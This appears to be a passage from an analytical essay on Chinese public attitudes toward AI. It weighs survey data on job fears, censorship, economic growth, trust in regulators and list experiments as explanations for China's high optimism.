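Uncontrolled AI came thirteenth out of 17, but most of the scores were close together, and respondents put it above nuclear war and terrorism. The students in the 2024 survey published by the Jamestown Foundation ranked misaligned AI below nuclear war, but they were ranking causes of human extinction. The Tsinghua question was about threats to China, so a respondent might have been thinking of an American superintelligence that China couldn't control. The question also combines how likely the event is with how bad it would be.

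In September 2026 The Straits Times republished a New York Times report with a photo caption saying that AI doomsday warnings feel "remote and distinctly Western" to many in China. They may feel that way to many people, but three in ten adults in an online survey rated the danger as high or very high, so it is hardly unknown to the public. The survey was conducted about a year before Xi's July 2026 speech and the *Qiushi* essay, so respondents' concern did not come from either.

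Respondents rated misuse of AI by people above loss of control, much as Chen Yixin did in his list of risks. The match could reflect official influence. It could also be common sense, since by 2025 people had already seen plenty of false information online, while an uncontrolled superintelligence was still hypothetical.

### Fear for jobs

In almost every country the Melbourne researchers studied, people were most concerned about cybersecurity or the loss of human contact. The five exceptions were China, Egypt, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, where job loss came first or tied for first. The general figures for optimism don't show this concern about jobs.

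The essay in Asterisk explains how people can fear for their jobs and still hurry to adopt the technology that threatens them. In the late 1990s the government let much of state industry merge, shrink or collapse, and by the end of 1999 more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs. The north-east suffered most. In Shenyang's Tiexi district, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. State employers had often provided housing, medical care, pensions and childcare as well as wages, so a worker could lose all of these in one day.

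At the same time, people on the south-eastern coast were getting rich. Neighbours whose fortunes diverged quickly tended to attribute the difference to individual effort, and officials encouraged them to. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the next opportunity will be left out for good. This fear led people to learn English around 2000 and programming in the 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies to have engineers install the AI agent OpenClaw on their phones.

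If this is right, high adoption is partly a symptom of anxiety, and a pollster who asks whether AI is "beneficial" can't tell that anxiety from enthusiasm. Someone who believes that AI is good for the nation but dangerous for their own career can truthfully say yes. The essay quotes the economist Nie Huihua, who compared the layoffs to major surgery without which the patient would have died. Respondents may see AI as similarly painful but necessary.

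People queued to install the OpenClaw agent despite repeated government warnings about its security, which supports the argument. So does the feeling among Edelman's respondents that AI is being forced on them. Tencent and Fudan researchers also found that many people feared losing out to someone who understood AI better, which fits the argument too.

However, Edelman's question about being left behind counts against the simplest version. Chinese respondents were much less likely than Americans to expect it at every level of income:

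| Expect people like themselves to be left behind by generative AI | China (%) | US (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | 36 | 65 |
| Middle half | 25 | 50 |
| Richest quarter | 21 | 47 |

The two findings can be reconciled, since people who have just caught the bus may feel safe precisely because they were afraid of missing it. But then the theory would fit nearly any answer. A better test would be whether people in the north-east, or those who were working in the 1990s, adopt AI more anxiously than others. According to Asterisk, the mentality has since spread across regions and classes, which may be true but makes this test less useful.

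American fears about jobs may also be stronger because Americans trust employers less. Seventy percent of Americans thought business leaders were probably not fully honest with employees about job cuts, compared with 39 percent of people in China. The difference may be because Chinese workers have better employers or better prospects, or because they see less news about dishonest employers.

### Censorship and favourable coverage

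Official outlets and censors have tried to influence what people hear about some risks of AI. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?*, a New York Times report from March 2026, describes how crashes involving self-driving cars drew wide attention online before censors removed posts about them. State media compared worries that taxi drivers would lose their jobs to the Luddite movement, in which English textile workers smashed machines in the 1810s. China also bans independent trade unions, which in the West have been among the loudest critics of AI.

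Deleting posts about crashes would keep people from learning how often the technology fails. Calling drivers Luddites would acknowledge their fear but present it as backward, which may discourage others from sharing it or admitting to it. The ban on unions removes an organisation that might have collected the drivers' complaints and kept them in the news.

If these measures made the public optimistic, people who rely on official news should be more optimistic than those who read foreign news or heard about the crashes from friends. People should also worry least about the subjects that official outlets and censors work hardest to play down. But job loss was at or near the top of Chinese respondents' concerns despite the Luddite comparison. Deletion also failed to keep the crashes secret, because they had already attracted wide attention. Both fears might have been greater without these measures,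 but no poll has measured by how much.

Comparisons with other countries give a rough idea of how much there is left for Chinese media to explain. In the Melbourne survey, an average of 50 percent in emerging economies and 38 percent in advanced ones thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. The gap of 34 points between China and the United States can be divided as follows:

- The United States was 3 points below the average for advanced economies.
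- The average for emerging economies was 12 points above the average for advanced ones.
- China was 19 points above the average for emerging economies.

At least 15 of the 34 points therefore don't depend on anything peculiar to China. The other 19 might, but the media are only one of the things that set China apart. Nigerians were more optimistic than the Chinese, at 74 percent, although the Nigerian sample leaned heavily towards educated city dwellers. Some other optimistic countries, such as Egypt and Saudi Arabia, also control their press tightly, so the average for emerging economies may also partly reflect censorship.

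State media can't easily explain how Chinese opinion has changed over time. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of Chinese people who told Ipsos that AI had more benefits than drawbacks rose by 9 points. Chinese coverage of AI was already very favourable in the 2010s, so its tone alone doesn't explain the later rise. Over the same three years, the share rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, which have no central propaganda department. Opinion in those countries started much lower and had more room to rise, but something other than Chinese media was clearly making people there warmer towards AI.

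### Growth, useful products and trust in regulators

Many Chinese scholars and investors told the New York Times that people expect technology to improve their lives because it has done so before. The technology writer Afra Wang described a grandmother who once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops online on a Xiaomi phone while delivery drones fly overhead. If this explanation is right, older Chinese people should be unusually optimistic for their age, because they have seen the most change.

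Edelman's figures fit the idea that fast growth made Chinese people optimistic about AI. Trust in AI was 88 percent among Chinese people under 35 and 86 percent among those aged 55 and over, while in Britain it fell from 59 to 18 percent between the same age groups. But older people who join Chinese online panels may be unusually fond of technology, which would produce the same pattern. South Korea and Singapore also grew rich within living memory, and in the Melbourne survey 49 percent of respondents in South Korea and 47 percent in Singapore thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks. Both figures are well above the average for advanced economies but about 20 points below China's, so fast growth probably explains only part of Chinese optimism.

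Chinese companies have put AI into things people use every day, which may also matter. Apps offer AI help with choosing shoes or a restaurant, medical chatbots spare patients long queues, and most leading models are free. Bai Guo, a business school professor in Shanghai, told the New York Times that people find this interesting and useful, while unemployment and inequality still feel remote. In the Melbourne survey, 82 percent of Chinese respondents had experienced or seen benefits from AI. S&P Global Market Intelligence's *China leads the charge in GenAI adoption in Asia-Pacific* (2026) reports that 89 percent of online adults in China had used AI tools in the past year, nearly double the share in 2024.

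If useful products create optimism, people who use AI more should like it more. Across all 47 countries, the Melbourne researchers found a correlation of 0.48 between trusting AI and using it, which means differences in use statistically account for about 23 percent of the differences in trust. But the cause could run the other way, since people who already trust AI are more likely to try it. Use doesn't guarantee enthusiasm either. In South Korea, 79 percent of online adults used AI tools, not far behind China, but the Melbourne figure for benefits was 20 points lower than China's.

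The state also promotes the use of AI. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for AI to reach more than 70 percent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. If people like AI because they use it, and use it partly because officials pressed companies and hospitals to adopt it, the government has changed public opinion through policy rather than through state media.

Some people also trust AI because they trust the government to control it. Parents told the New York Times that they let their children use AI toys because they believed the authorities would not let models produce anything harmful. In the Melbourne survey, 69 percent of Chinese respondents thought current safeguards were sufficient. Other countries show a similar pattern. People in Singapore and Indonesia are fairly optimistic about AI, and according to Stanford HAI, 81 percent and 76 percent of them, respectively, trusted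 their own government to regulate it responsibly. In the United States, only 31 percent did, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

But this trust seems to rest more on a general impression than on knowledge of the rules. Only 49 percent of Chinese respondents were aware of any Chinese regulations or policies on AI. Even if all of them thought the safeguards were sufficient, another 20 percent of respondents must have thought so without being aware of any. They may have good reasons to trust the government in general, or they may have absorbed years of official news about firm and competent management. In the second case, trust in regulators would itself be a result of media influence rather than a separate explanation.

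### What list experiments can reveal

Respondents might also be hiding their worries. If that explains much of the optimism, people should be noticeably less optimistic when nobody can tell how they answered. Pollsters treat some questions as too sensitive for China. In the other four countries, Edelman asked people about their political leanings and whether they trusted government leaders to tell the truth about AI, but it asked neither question in China. It did ask Chinese respondents whether they trusted AI, scientists and company heads, which suggests it thought these subjects were safer.

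Researchers use list experiments to get round this fear. They divide respondents at random into two groups. One group sees a list of four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for the Communist Party. Respondents report only how many statements they agree with, so the researchers never learn whether any particular person agrees with the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, the extra statement must account for the difference of 0.6, because the groups were chosen at random. That means about 60 percent of people agree with it.

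This secrecy makes the estimate much less precise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 12 percentage points. Asking the same 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about 3 points. The secrecy can also fail. Anyone who agrees with all five statements reveals their answer to the sensitive one, and face-to-face interviewers report that some people count on their fingers.

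A list experiment in China, described by the University of Southern California's Dornsife college, put support for the party between 50 and 70 percent, compared with about 90 percent when people were asked directly. Direct questions overstated support by up to 28.5 percentage points. But results vary a lot. In face-to-face interviews for the World Values Survey in 2012 and 2013, a list experiment found only 4 points more distrust of the central government than direct questions did, while two online samples produced gaps of 25 and 28 points on similar questions. Respondents may have trusted the method less in person, or online samples may contain more people with critical views to hide. Many people worry about surveillance even when questions are indirect, so list experiments may miss some criticism.

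These experiments were about the party and the government, not AI. They are useful here mainly for setting a rough upper limit. If Chinese respondents exaggerated their optimism about AI by the full 28.5 points, the results would change as follows:

| Question | China, as reported (%) | China, after subtracting 28.5 | US, as reported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks for me personally | 69 | 40.5 | 35 |
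| I trust AI | 87 | 58.5 | 32 |

Even after this very large correction, Chinese respondents would still be more optimistic than Americans, though only slightly on the Melbourne question. The real correction is probably much smaller, because saying that a chatbot makes you nervous is far less dangerous than saying that you don't support the party. Respondents can also complain about jobs or deepfakes without criticising the government, and 86 percent of them in the Melbourne survey asked for laws and action against AI misinformation.

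A list experiment on AI would be easy to run. Researchers could add "I worry that AI will take my job" to one list and "I worry that people will lose control of AI" to another. If both estimates were close to the answers people give when asked directly, preference falsification would be a poor explanation of Chinese optimism. The estimate for loss of control would be especially useful, because the politically safe answer may have changed since the party's leaders and theory journal began discussing it.

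### How much influence have state media been shown to have?

The Tsinghua security survey included an experiment on whether news can change Chinese opinions, though it tested opinions of the United States rather than of AI. Respondents read positive, negative or neutral news reports about trade between China and the United States, except for a control group that read nothing. Everyone then rated the United States out of 100.

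| What respondents read first | Average rating of the United States |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.67 |
| Positive reports | 48.05 |
| Neutral reports | 49.82 |
| Negative reports | 35.27 |

People who read positive reports rated the United States almost 13 points higher than people who read negative ones. If the researchers assigned the groups at random, the tone of a few articles caused the difference, which an ordinary poll couldn't establish. But neutral reports raised the rating slightly more than positive ones did, so more favourable news didn't always produce a better opinion. Respondents answered straight after reading, and the effect may have worn off within days.

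It is unclear whether opinions about AI would move as much. Most Chinese people have never been to the United States and depend on others for their impressions of it. In the same survey, 80.55 percent said they learned about other countries from news reports. But nearly nine in ten online adults have used AI themselves, so they can compare a glowing article about a chatbot with their own experience of its mistakes. In the Melbourne survey, 62 percent of Chinese respondents had come across inaccurate results from AI. Nobody has experienced superintelligence, so coverage could influence beliefs about loss of control or extinction much more than it influences general optimism.

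There is therefore much better evidence that state media tried to shape Chinese views of AI than that they succeeded. Censors removed posts about crashes, and state outlets belittled the fears of taxi drivers. The Tsinghua experiment makes it plausible that such efforts can work. But none of the polls measured how optimistic the same people would have been if they had seen different news, so the effect could be anywhere from negligible to most of China's 19-point lead over other emerging economies.

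Researchers could narrow this range with the Tsinghua design, showing some respondents reports of a self-driving crash, others an article comparing taxi drivers to Luddites and others nothing, then asking about AI again a month later. The Tsinghua team also recorded whether people got their news from central media, commercial sites, social media or foreign outlets, although its table of threats does not break down the answers by news source. Researchers could test the effect of official warnings by repeating the question on uncontrolled AI now that Xi and *Qiushi* have spoken about the danger. If concern rose well above 30 percent, and rose most among people who follow the central media, those warnings would be the most likely reason.
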